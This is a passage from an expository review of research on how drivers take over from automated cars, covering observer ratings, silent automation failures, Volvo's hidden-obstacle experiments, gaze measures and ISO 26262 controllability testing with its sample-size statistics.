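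Another approach is to standardise the whole test. In the *PADA-AD Test*, drivers do a visual task while the car drives itself, and the hazard appears only at the moment of the takeover request, so every driver starts equally unprepared. However, regularly glancing at the road helps drivers less than it would in real traffic, where hazards rarely appear so suddenly.

### Ratings by trained observers

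Naujoks and colleagues asked trained raters to watch videos of takeovers and give each one a single score. They adapted their Take-Over Controllability rating from a method for judging whether drugs or medicines impair someone's driving. Raters check first for a crash or loss of control, then for danger, then for errors, and finally for minor flaws.

| Rating | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
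| 10 | Not controllable | Collision, leaving the road, skidding |
| 7–9 | Endangerment | Near crash, or passing dangerously close to another car |
| 4–6 | Driving error | Crossing a lane marking, changing lane without a mirror check, braking too hard |
| 2–3 | Imprecision | Jerky steering, taking over with one hand, hesitating between pedals |
| 1 | No fault seen | |

Within a category, raters choose the number based on how many faults they saw and how serious they were. They may also move a driver with many imprecisions up into the error range. Before starting, raters learn how the automation works and what the ideal response to the event would have been. This training takes about three hours, plus about two more for practice ratings and discussion.

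The method depends on raters agreeing with each other, which Naujoks and colleagues measured with weighted kappa. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it gives partial credit for near agreement. In the first trial, five raters scored 45 videos, and their average kappa was 0.44. The researchers attributed the low agreement to one rater who had missed errors, but leaving that person out raised the average only to 0.50.

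After the researchers clarified the rules, two of the five raters scored the same videos again, and their agreement on the five broad categories reached 0.88. That figure is probably too high, because both had already seen the videos and the researchers had used the raters' feedback to revise the rules. The later trial is a better guide. Three new raters scored 66 simulator takeovers, and their agreement reached 0.67. Their ratings of six takeovers still differed by more than three points, which can be the difference between "imprecision" and "endangerment".

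In the same 66 takeovers, the observers' ratings rose with maximum sideways acceleration, with a correlation of 0.67. No other measure's correlation reached 0.4. Drivers who braked later tended to get worse ratings, but the time of the first steering input had no significant relationship with the rating. The correlation with sideways acceleration may be strong partly because raters can easily see a sharp swerve on video.

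### What driving assessors look for

The observers in these trials applied a list of faults that researchers had drawn up. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) instead asked what professional driving assessors would want to see. They recruited eight assessors who train new examiners at the Dutch driving-test organisation, and had them use a simulated Level 3 traffic-jam system on real, congested roads.

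The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition with a screen showing the road ahead. In this Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a hired driver in the front stood in for the automation, though a form had told the assessors this in advance. Their steering wheel and pedals did not control the car. They "took over" by pressing two buttons, after which the hired driver drove normally. The study therefore has no data on how well the assessors could steer or brake. Its evidence is what they said while thinking aloud during drives that averaged 73 minutes.

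They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without one. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings. From these themes they proposed that a driving test should assess whether the candidate:

- checks the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead after a request, before steering or braking
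- looks for the reason for the request
- takes over without a request when the automation is holding up other traffic
- confirms whether the car or the driver is in control, and operates the buttons reliably

Some of the assessors' confusion about the cause, the second item, may reflect requests that had no cause, because the experimenters were allowed to issue them at random.

Checking all round before braking also takes time. In the earlier example, a driver who spent an extra half second on the mirrors would have to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 7.5. At 60 km/h, the top speed of the simulated system, the driver would need only 5.6 m/s², even with the mirror check. The advice therefore suits a traffic jam better than a motorway emergency. The assessors largely avoided the delay by watching the traffic all along. One explained, "I know what is coming because I keep looking in those mirrors".

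Conditional automation (Level 3) is supposed to free the driver from continuous monitoring. If a good takeover requires that monitoring, the driver of a Level 3 car has much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues accept that their experts are not typical, and one assessor attributed his alertness to his profession. They argue that a test should still demand this standard, much as pilots must show that they can fly manually before they train on advanced autopilots. That is a reasonable rule for licensing drivers, but a carmaker has to design for owners who will use the freedom the system gives them.

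### Drivers' own ratings and measured performance

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined how different aspects of a takeover relate to one another. The experiment, at Delft University of Technology, had the same simulator design as the study of adaptive time budgets. The team analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, using ten measures:

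- three reaction times: pressing the takeover button, looking at the road, and making the first deliberate input
- three ratings by the driver: whether the time was sufficient, how risky the takeover felt, and how satisfied the driver was with it
- four measurements of driving: minimum time to collision, and maximum steering angle, acceleration and braking

The researchers then tried to predict each measure with a machine-learning model. They started with personal characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. Next they added situation awareness (how well the driver grasped what was happening on the road) or spare capacity (how far the driver's ability exceeded the demands of the task). They estimated both from questionnaires and eye movements.

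Situation awareness mainly improved predictions of the quickest reactions, cutting the typical error by 9% for the button press and 10% for the first look at the road. Spare capacity improved predictions of takeover quality more, cutting the error by 37% for satisfaction, 26% for perceived risk, and 10% to 14% for maximum steering, acceleration and braking. Neither significantly improved predictions of minimum time to collision. A driver may brake smoothly and still pass close to the obstacle, so smoothness and closeness need separate measures.

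Liang and colleagues did not directly correlate the ratings with the measurements, so there is only indirect evidence on whether drivers can tell how well they did, and it is mixed. Drivers with less spare capacity were less satisfied and also braked harder, so satisfaction and performance have something in common. But the large improvement for satisfaction is partly circular, because drivers rated their own ability in the same questionnaire, just after the takeover, and someone who felt it had gone badly would probably give low marks to both. Satisfied drivers also tended to look in the mirrors less and to be more willing to take risks, which the Dutch assessors would be unlikely to count in their favour.

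In the Delft data, drivers who looked at the side mirrors more tended to steer, accelerate and brake more sharply. Liang and colleagues interpret the extra glances as a sign of low spare capacity, whereas the assessors see such glances as a sign of competence. Traffic may explain the difference. The simulated road had 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and a busier road requires both more mirror checks and more abrupt manoeuvres. The models did not include traffic density as a predictor, so they cannot distinguish a struggling driver from a careful one in heavy traffic.

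### Physiological signals and the traffic situation

Drivers can't fill in a questionnaire just before an emergency, so researchers have looked for bodily signals that could show in advance how well a driver will take over. Some earlier studies found that heart rate and skin conductance helped to predict reaction time, time to collision and acceleration. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared such signals with the effect of the hazard itself. In a simulator at Villanova University, 38 drivers faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. Before each request to take over, they had no task, held a conversation, or did a memory task.

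The hazard affected the drivers' behavior much more than the task did. With no task, drivers took an average of about 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian hazard and 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed car. Average braking was 3.3 m/s² for the pedestrian and 2.1 m/s² for the crashed car. Neither task had a significant overall effect on these measures, although both changed some details of braking in the crash scenario.

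The physiological signals followed a different pattern. Drivers had fewer sweat responses in the skin, a common sign of arousal, when they had a task, while heart rate variability showed no significant overall difference. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do is itself demanding. A simpler explanation may be that the stretches of driving without a task were longer, leaving more time for sweat responses, because the number per minute did not differ significantly.

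Azimi and colleagues do not report testing whether a driver's physiological signals before a takeover request predict how the same driver then brakes and steers, so these results do not establish that such signals fail to predict takeover quality. A signal may also be hard to interpret without a record of what is normal for that person, so the companion study, *Steering through Time*, recorded participants' heart rhythms with a wristband for a week beforehand.

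The evidence that the hazard matters is stronger, but the size of its effect is uncertain. As in the companion study, drivers met the pedestrian before the crash, so practice may explain part of the difference. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once per second, too seldom to capture a brief peak in braking. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver may have good reason to wait and see what a pedestrian does. Comparisons of two cars should use the same hazards for both, because changing the hazard could easily affect the results more than a difference between the designs.

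### A driver who brakes hard and endangers the car behind

In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 90 m ahead. The driver brakes after one second at just over 7.5 m/s² and stops just short of the vehicle. Another car is following 30 m behind, a gap of one second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the braking. By then the following car has used 45 of the 90 m it has to stop in. It needs to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, and may well hit the car in front.

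This takeover was a success by the measures that concern only the obstacle ahead, because the driver responded quickly and did not hit it. Maximum braking would show that the stop was violent, but it would be the same on an empty road. Observers using the Take-Over Controllability rating would give at least 4 if the following driver had to brake, 7 to 9 if the cars came dangerously close, and 10 if they collided. If no car was following, they would still record the hard braking as an error, but under the rating's instructions they must not imagine a car that was not there. The same action can therefore receive very different ratings depending on the traffic behind.

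The Dutch assessors would also consider what the driver knew. One described checking the mirrors during a takeover in case he had to brake abruptly and there was "someone on my bumper". A driver who looks, sees the car behind and moves into a free lane has made a better decision than one who brakes without looking. But if the next lane is full, looking does not help, because a driver with 60 m left has to brake just as hard either way.

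Whether an unavoidable emergency stop counts as a bad takeover depends on whether the test is judging the driver or the car. A test of the driver should not penalise someone who had no better option. Naujoks and colleagues deliberately rate the driver, the automation and the situation together, so the stop still counts against the design. That is the right choice for a carmaker, because the carmaker can change the design. If the takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, the obstacle would be 210 m away. A driver who took three seconds to start braking would then need to brake at only 3.75 m/s², and the same inattentive follower could stop by braking at about 4.3 m/s². This slower takeover would be safer for both cars, but an experiment can show this only if it includes a car behind.

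## Silent failures: when the car gives no warning

In most of the experiments described so far, the car signalled the driver to take over and the researchers measured what happened next. In a silent failure, the automation does the wrong thing or fails to act, and no light or sound alerts the driver. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual causes: a malfunction, a limit that the system cannot detect, or an object that it misclassifies or misses. The fault often prevents the warning as well, because a car that has not detected a lorry across its path cannot warn the driver about it.

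### What counts as silent

| Event | What the car does | What the driver has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Announced failure | Reaches a problem and issues a takeover request | The request |
| Silent failure | Stops working as its makers intended, with no signal | The car's movement and the road |
| Known system limit | Works as intended, but its makers never built it for this situation | The manual, and then the road |
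| Unwanted action | Brakes or swerves for something that is not there | A sudden movement |

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) stress that a silent failure differs from a known limit, which the maker has declared, often in the manual. In the best-known experiments in this field, Volvo hid an obstacle behind another car. By that definition these experiments concern a known limit, because the drivers had heard beforehand that the car might not deal with objects in its lane. The two are hard for a driver to tell apart, since the car carries on in both cases, but a carmaker cannot tell drivers beforehand about a fault it has not found.

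The car usually gives no warning of an unwanted action either. The jolt makes the action hard to miss, but the driver has to undo something the car has just done instead of doing something it failed to do.

### Staging a failure and timing the response

Steering failures are the easiest to stage. In a simulator, the researcher switches the steering off in a curve or adds a small error to it, and the car begins to drift. In a real car, a hidden driver can do the same by hand. Researchers stage a missed obstacle by putting something in the lane and making sure the car does not react to it. Carmakers' own systems fail too rarely for researchers to rely on real failures, so nearly all these failures are scripted.

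Response time is harder to measure in a silent failure than after a takeover request. After a request, researchers measure from a signal the driver can perceive. In a silent failure, they measure from the start of the failure, before the driver has noticed it, so takeover time includes both the time to notice and the time to respond. A long takeover time may only mean that the failure was mild and gave the driver little to notice at first.

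Many researchers therefore measure how much time is left before harm would occur. If the car is drifting, they calculate the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody acted. If there is an obstacle, they record how many seconds remained before the car would reach it when the driver first steered or braked. If a driver never responds and the experimenter steps in after, say, six seconds, researchers can record the response time as "at least six seconds" and use a statistical model that accepts incomplete times.

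### Steering that quietly stops

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested how non-driving tasks (NDRTs) affect a driver's chance of catching a silent failure. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, a partially automated car drove thirty people along a motorway at 70 mph. Each driver went through 12 failures, half on straights and half on curves. In each one, the automation switched off and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees. The team had checked in advance that this shift was hard to detect.

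In one drive, participants read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also played a touchscreen game that involved finding the upward arrow in a grid of 16. They eventually caught all 360 failures, taking over after an average of about 1.5 seconds with the signs alone and 2.2 seconds when they also played the game. The paper's text swaps these two averages, apparently by mistake, since it also states that the game slowed people down. In 50 of 356 usable cases, the centre of the car strayed into another lane, and 35 of those happened during the game.

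Drivers took over sooner on curves, after 1.5 seconds compared with 2.4 on straights, yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on curves. A rough calculation shows how that can be. Suppose the wheel simply straightened when the steering failed. A car travelling at speed *v* would then leave a curve of radius *R* sideways by about

(*vt*)²/(2*R*)

after *t* seconds. At 70 mph, or 31.3 m/s, on the simulated curve of 1,000 m radius, that is 1.1 m after 1.5 seconds and nearly 2 m after 2 seconds. The centre of a car in a lane 3.65 m wide crosses the line after 1.8 m. An average driver would start steering just in time, and one who was half a second slower would not.

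These results are close to the best one could hope for, because the drivers had read that the automation would fail at certain points with no other warning, and the failures came every one to three minutes. Drivers also got faster with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first failure of each type to 1.6 at the third. The failures were not wholly silent either, since a dashboard display changed when the automation switched off. With only the signs to read, drivers directed 19% of their fixations at the area around that display in the 10 seconds before a failure. If a car did not detect its own fault, the display would still show that the automation was working.

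### How the response depends on the failure

Mole and colleagues varied the size of the steering error, which Louw and colleagues kept fixed. Their simulated car steered itself round a tight bend, and at some point in each 15-second trial the researchers added a constant error to its rate of turn. Some errors were negligible and others needed quick action. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half of the trials they also kept count of target letters in a spoken stream, which added mental load but left their eyes free.

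Let *F* be the time to lane crossing when the failure begins, and *M* the time to lane crossing that remains when the driver takes over. The average response followed a straight line:

*M* ≈ 0.33 + 0.36*F*

If a failure would take the car out of its lane in 5 seconds, the typical driver takes over after about 2.9 seconds, with 2.1 left. If it would take only 2.5 seconds, the driver takes over after about 1.3 seconds, with 1.2 left. If drivers had a fixed reaction time, each extra second before the car left its lane would give them one more second at takeover. If they always waited for the same margin, the time left would stay the same. The actual increase is between the two. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see over time, so that a small error watched for long enough triggers the same response as a large one seen briefly.

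The counting task reduced the remaining margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also made drivers' steering corrections about 12% smaller than they would have been with the same margin but no counting task, even though a late response calls for a larger correction.

The most useful finding for safety is that about 61% of the variability in the margin came from differences between responses by the same person, and about 35% from differences between people. A driver who catches one failure early may well catch the next one late, so a carmaker could not remove most of the risk by identifying slow drivers. Without the counting task, the standard deviation was about 30% of the average margin. For the failure that leaves 1.2 seconds on average, roughly 1 response in 40 would therefore come with half a second or less to spare.

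Drivers in the experiment always took over before reaching the edge of the lane, and left the road afterwards only nine times. But when Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate plausible failures on real roads, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. The experiment understated the risk in two ways. Every trial contained an error, so participants knew one was coming, and the calculation treated the car as a single point, although the side of a real car is about 0.9 m closer to the line than its centre.

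Neither experiment included failures with an alert, so neither can separate the effect of the missing alert from that of the failure itself. A simulator study that compared silent and alerted failures found that drivers took only slightly longer on average to take over when there was no alert. After taking over, though, they came closer to a collision and accelerated more violently than after an alerted failure, and the difference was large enough to matter for safety.

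### Failures that drivers do not expect

People do much worse when nobody has told them that a failure is coming. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a test with the inspection company DEKRA in which 36 people rode in an automated car on a closed circuit. After several uneventful laps, the car did one of four things:

- drove over the stop line at a stop sign
- drifted slowly into the opposite lane
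- swerved suddenly to avoid an obstacle that was not there
- issued a takeover warning for no reason

Half of the experiment tested the effect of monitoring. One group watched the automation and could intervene, while the other did a visually demanding task on a tablet. A takeover counted as successful if the driver responded correctly before the point of a possible collision.

Both groups coped with the false alarm. In the three events without a warning, between 58% and 89% of takeovers failed in the group with the tablet, depending on the event, and between 24% and 61% failed in the group watching the road. The percentages are imprecise because the two groups had only 36 people in total, but they are far from the perfect detection that Louw and colleagues recorded. The tests differed in many ways. The Leeds drivers only had to notice eventually, and, most obviously, they knew what to expect.

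The drivers with the tablet were doing what conditional automation permits. A driver who does this relies entirely on the takeover request, and the results suggest that most would not intervene in time if the request never came. The failures among drivers who were watching are harder to understand, but Volvo's experiments offer an explanation.

### The obstacle behind the car ahead

Of the 106 drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 76 took part in the second and third experiments. Each supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then did not respond to an obstacle.

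Pipkorn and colleagues describe the test track as a rural road near Gothenburg with no other traffic. The test car was a Volvo XC90, and a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car followed another XC90, steered by a robot, at up to 70 km/h. Sixteen participants had received written instructions, and the other 60 had received classroom training. All had been told to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and the examples they were given included objects in the lane. If they looked away often or for long, they got a message to watch the road, followed by a sound if they ignored it.

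The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. About three seconds later, the car ahead blocked their view. When the obstacle was about 60 m, or 3 seconds, away, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing it. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, although it was avoidable. At 70 km/h, a driver who began braking one second after the obstacle reappeared had about 40 m left and needed to decelerate at 4.7 m/s², which is firm but well within what a car can do. The next lane was also empty, and nearly all the drivers who avoided the obstacle did so by steering.

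| Condition | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |

The similar rates for the two obstacles matter because a driver might reasonably decide to run over a garbage bag, but few would choose to hit a car.

All but one of the 76 participants had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention at the critical moment does not explain the crashes either. Half of the participants had visibly reacted, such as by changing expression or stretching their neck, more than seven seconds before they reached the obstacle, yet the typical driver did not steer until less than two seconds before. One second before reaching the obstacle, every driver who avoided a crash had at least one hand on the wheel and had started to steer. About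 a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

### Expectation mismatch

The Volvo researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle and were waiting for the car to deal with it. They called this an expectation mismatch. Interviews after the drive supported this conclusion. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite what they had been told. All 21 also rated their trust in it as high.

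Expecting the car to help was not enough to cause a crash, however. Among the drivers who avoided the obstacle, 74% had also expected the car to act or had been unsure whether it would. The groups differed in whether drivers gave up that expectation in time. Of those who avoided the obstacle, 85% reported realising that they needed to act, though some realised it late, whereas 77% of those who crashed reported realising it too late or never. The drivers gave these accounts after they knew the outcome, and those who had crashed had an obvious reason to blame the car.

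An experiment on braking gives better evidence for the mechanism. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) compared drivers using ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed, with drivers using adaptive cruise control, which also brakes for the car ahead. When the car ahead braked, the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning. Drivers using it braked later than those with ordinary cruise control. Neither group had to press the accelerator, so foot position is unlikely to explain the difference.

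The explanation turns on looming, the rate at which an object grows in the driver's view. An object of width *W* at distance *d* spans an angle of about *W*/*d*. If the gap closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of

*Wv*/*d*²

At the Volvo speed, the image of a car 1.8 m wide grows by about half a degree per second at 60 m and four times as fast at 30 m. A driver in manual control treats this growth as a sign that something is wrong, and brakes. A driver who expects the automation to brake also expects some growth first, because every normal approach looks that way when the automation is working. Only growth beyond that is surprising, and half the distance may be gone before there is enough of it for the driver to react.

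The same pattern could also arise if supervising a machine lowers a driver's arousal, so that evidence of danger builds up more slowly. This could happen even if the driver expects nothing in particular from the car. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues built a model of each explanation, and both models reproduced the main trends in the braking times. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because keeping drivers alert would not necessarily correct their expectations of the car.

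All 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments used automation, so the experiments also don't show how many people driving manually would have hit the same obstacle. That number is probably small, given how much time drivers had, but without it the experiments can't establish how many of the 21 crashes the automation caused.

### Hands on the wheel

When the Volvo team ran its tests, European rules required a warning if a driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 15 seconds, while most American states had no such rule. Pipkorn and colleagues tested whether holding the wheel helps, using the 60 drivers from the third experiment. Half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for five seconds. Of those 30, 28 were holding it as the event approached.

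Keeping hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to when drivers began to steer. The typical driver in the hands-on group began 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Moving the hands to the wheel takes a fraction of a second, but these drivers took several seconds to decide that they needed to steer.

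The result applies to an obstacle ahead. If the steering fails, a driver who is holding the wheel may feel it move and resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road were required, as a penalty, to put their hands on the wheel. This requirement led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane. Holding the wheel may also keep drivers from using a phone.

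### Telling drivers what the car can do

If drivers crash because they expect too much of the car, a carmaker might try to correct their expectations in advance. The Volvo instructions were meant to do this, yet more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. Every group in the second and third experiments received instructions, so these tests cannot show how much the instructions helped. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied the information given to drivers.

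Researchers gave 96 people in Virginia one of two descriptions of the same Infiniti. According to one, the steering system kept the car centred and needed help only "in rare circumstances". According to the other, it made slight corrections and the driver would probably have to intervene. The researchers also varied the steering itself. One version handled most curves, while the other wandered between the lane markings and could not take a curve unaided. Half of the participants therefore heard an accurate description, and the rest heard one that overstated or understated what the system could do.

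Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then at 40 mph on a test track. On the track, they sent texts, watched videos or just drove. On the seventh run, a safety driver with a concealed second steering wheel steered the car over the right lane marking for half of the participants. For the other half, a car in front swerved away to reveal another that had braked sharply from 40 to 20 mph.

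Drivers who had heard the flattering description had about three times the odds of driving mostly hands-off just before the event, although the uncertainty ranged from no difference to nine times the odds. Neither the description nor the quality of the steering significantly affected how long the event took to resolve. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted after six seconds, and an experimenter stepped in.

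That is weaker evidence against training than it looks. Both descriptions were about the steering, so there was no reason to expect them to affect how drivers responded to a slow car ahead. In addition, the outcome was the time until the whole event ended, which depends on the car as well as the driver.

When the slow car appeared, several drivers watched it and did not brake, because they wanted to "see what the car would do". The adaptive cruise control slowed their own car, so waiting did no harm, but the Volvo drivers who waited hit the obstacle. Someone who has only seen the car slow down by itself has every reason to wait again, and each event that the car handles well strengthens the habit. Experiencing a surprise made the Virginia drivers more careful for the rest of the session. They kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away from the road less while a video was playing.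 A single four-hour session cannot show how long this effect lasts.

### Displays that show what the car has missed

Advice given in a showroom is general, so it can't tell a driver whether the car has missed a particular pedestrian. Wang and colleagues tested windscreen displays that might provide this information. One drew a coloured box around each object the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. A control group had no display. In a silent failure, the box around the hazard was missing, or the planned path ran straight through it.

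Each driver faced six such failures. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed, and on average drivers acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision. They had about a second more when the hazard was in view from the start than when it emerged from behind something, such as a parked car. They had about 0.6 seconds less at night than during the day.

Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the displays, but they argue for an indirect one, because drivers with a display rated their own awareness of the situation more highly, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. The boxes alone raised awareness most. Adding the planned path gave less benefit, perhaps because it cluttered the windscreen. The displays that included the path also raised trust in a system that was about to fail.

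The indirect effect is doubtful because participants rated their awareness after each event. A driver who has just failed to notice a pedestrian knows it, and will give a low rating for that reason alone. The displays might also help less in a real car, because the researchers scripted the overlays to always reveal the failure. A real system could draw a perfect box around a pedestrian and still not brake. Even when the box is missing, the driver has to notice its absence, which is harder than noticing a flashing light.

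### What gaze measures capture and miss

Most of these experiments recorded where drivers looked. An eye tracker estimates the direction of gaze many times a second, and software assigns each gaze point to a region such as the road, a mirror or the dashboard. Louw and colleagues counted gaze points as one fixation if they stayed within 5 degrees for a quarter of a second. Researchers use such data to calculate how soon a driver looks up, how long each glance lasts, and what share of the time the driver looks at the road. A common measure is per cent road centre, the share of gaze directed straight ahead.

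These measures are good at detecting a driver who cannot have seen the problem. In the Leeds experiment, the touchscreen game cut the share of fixations on the road ahead in the 10 seconds before a failure from about 75% to 34%, and drivers took over more slowly. After the failure, drivers who had been playing looked at the road and the dashboard but hardly ever at the side mirrors, so they steered with little idea of what was beside them. But 15 lane excursions happened with the signs but no game, when drivers were mostly looking at the road.

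In Volvo's tests, gaze during the emergency was almost useless for telling who would crash, because nearly everyone was looking at the obstacle. Gaze during the preceding half-hour was more informative. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined 54 of the drivers and found three warning signs:

- spending little time looking at the road ahead
- a gaze that was unusually concentrated on the centre of the road
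- slow responses to the reminders to pay attention

The first two signs conflict, so a monitoring camera that scores drivers on looking straight ahead would catch the distracted ones but might give its highest scores to someone staring blankly through the windscreen. An algorithm that combined all three signs classified the drivers who crashed very accurately. However, it was trained on so few drivers that some of this accuracy could come from their peculiarities, and only a test on new drivers would show whether it does. The third sign seems the most promising because it records how a person responds to something rather than where their eyes point.

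### Asking drivers what they know

Gaze data don't measure a driver's grasp of the scene, which is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. To measure it, Endsley developed a freeze method. The simulator stops without warning, the screens go blank, and participants answer questions about the scene, such as where the nearest car was and whether it was gaining on them. The researcher then compares their answers with what was happening in the simulation.

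This avoids the main weakness of the ratings Wang and colleagues used, because the driver answers before any outcome is known and cannot score well just by feeling confident. Self-ratings can also be hard to interpret. In their results, Wang and colleagues report that drivers rated their awareness lower at night, but in the discussion they describe it as higher and base an account of night-time vigilance on that claim.

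A freeze is impractical in a moving car, and it tests memory as well as awareness. Repeated questions about nearby traffic also teach drivers to watch the traffic. The freeze interrupts the event too, so the researcher learns what the driver knew but not what the driver would have done.

The usual questions would probably have missed the problem in the Volvo obstacle test. If the test had been paused two seconds before impact, most of the drivers who crashed could presumably have reported that a car or a bag was in their lane and that they were closing on it. They were wrong about what their own car would do. To detect that error, the researcher would have to ask what the car was going to do about the obstacle, but asking would suggest that it might do nothing. A driver who has been asked once is no longer unsuspecting, so the experiment would need one group to question and another to leave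 alone until the obstacle appears.

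## Controllability: when a driver study becomes a pass or fail test

More than a quarter of the drivers in Volvo's obstacle tests crashed. A researcher can publish that figure and investigate the cause, but a carmaker has to decide whether the design is good enough to sell, which means deciding what share of drivers must cope. The share who can cope is the design's controllability, and engineers have rules for grading and testing it.

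### Severity, exposure and controllability

The grades come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety concerns what happens when an electronic part or its software goes wrong, for instance when a computer commands full steering for no reason. For each such fault, engineers consider the situations in which it could occur and rate three things:

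- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal)
- exposure, from E0 (the car is almost never in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) to E4 (it is in one for more than a tenth of its driving time)
- controllability, from C0 to C3

| Class | Name | Share of drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
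| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or no level if the risk is low. The level determines how strictly engineers must design and check the parts involved. For example, a fault might pull the steering hard to one side at motorway speed, with severity and exposure both rated at their highest. If fewer than 90% of drivers could keep control of the car, the fault gets level D, and dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million operating hours. If 90% could, the fault gets level C, and the limit is once in 10 million hours.

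The rate of harm is roughly the rate of the fault multiplied by the share of drivers who cannot control it. If one driver in ten cannot control a fault that occurs once in 10 million hours, harm follows about once in 100 million hours. A fault that nobody can control would have to be ten times rarer to cause harm equally often. Good evidence that drivers can control a fault can therefore save a carmaker a lot of engineering, which is a reason to be strict about the evidence.

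Under ISO 26262, engineers also assume that the driver is fit to drive, meaning neither drunk nor exhausted. This is reasonable for a brake fault in an ordinary car, but automation complicates it because supervising the car can make a driver drowsy or inattentive. A rested volunteer half an hour into a test may cope better than the same person after two hours on a motorway.

### When nothing is broken

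The multiplication works only if the dangerous event is rare, and many dangers of automated driving arise without a fault. If a car cannot recognise a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves away, it will miss the obstacle every time, even with every part working. Suppose a car meets this situation once in 10,000 hours and 90% of drivers cope. Harm then occurs once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as in the steering example, although the controllability class is the same.

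A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, give the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian because its developers never expected the unusual lighting. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and for ways drivers may foreseeably misuse the system. They must then improve the design or argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. They can look up the failure rate of a chip, but not how often a triggering condition occurs, because that depends on where and how people drive.

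Controllability also depends on whether the driver understands the car. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO applied the standard to mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about what the automation is doing or can do. A driver may think the car is slowing for traffic when it is only climbing a hill, or believe that emergency braking reacts to animals when it reacts only to vehicles. A search for faults would find nothing to fix in either case, because nothing has broken.

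### Why 20 drivers

To show that a situation is controllable, a carmaker can stage it for ordinary drivers who do not know what is coming. The usual rule is that if 20 out of 20 drivers cope, the carmaker may conclude that at least 85% of all drivers would. This rule comes from an older European code of practice for driver assistance, which Cao and colleagues used as the starting point for their own guidance.

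The number follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true share of drivers who can cope. If the drivers in the test are a random sample, the chance that all *n* of them cope is *pⁿ*. The danger is that a design with too low a share passes by luck. To keep that chance to 5% or less, which statisticians call 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that *pⁿ* ≤ 0.05 when *p* equals the required share. Taking logarithms gives

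*n* ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required share)

For a required share of 85%, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.85 = 2.996/0.1625 ≈ 18.4, so 19 drivers are enough. The code rounds this up to 20.

| Share to be shown | Drivers needed, all of whom must cope |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The code accepts 20 successes as evidence for class C2, which requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the fault, even though the test supports only 85%. This leniency is deliberate, presumably to keep the test affordable. A fault that 88% of drivers can control belongs in C3 but would pass the C2 test about 8% of the time.

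Carmakers have more reason to complain about what happens to good designs. With 20 drivers, the chance of passing is *p*²⁰:

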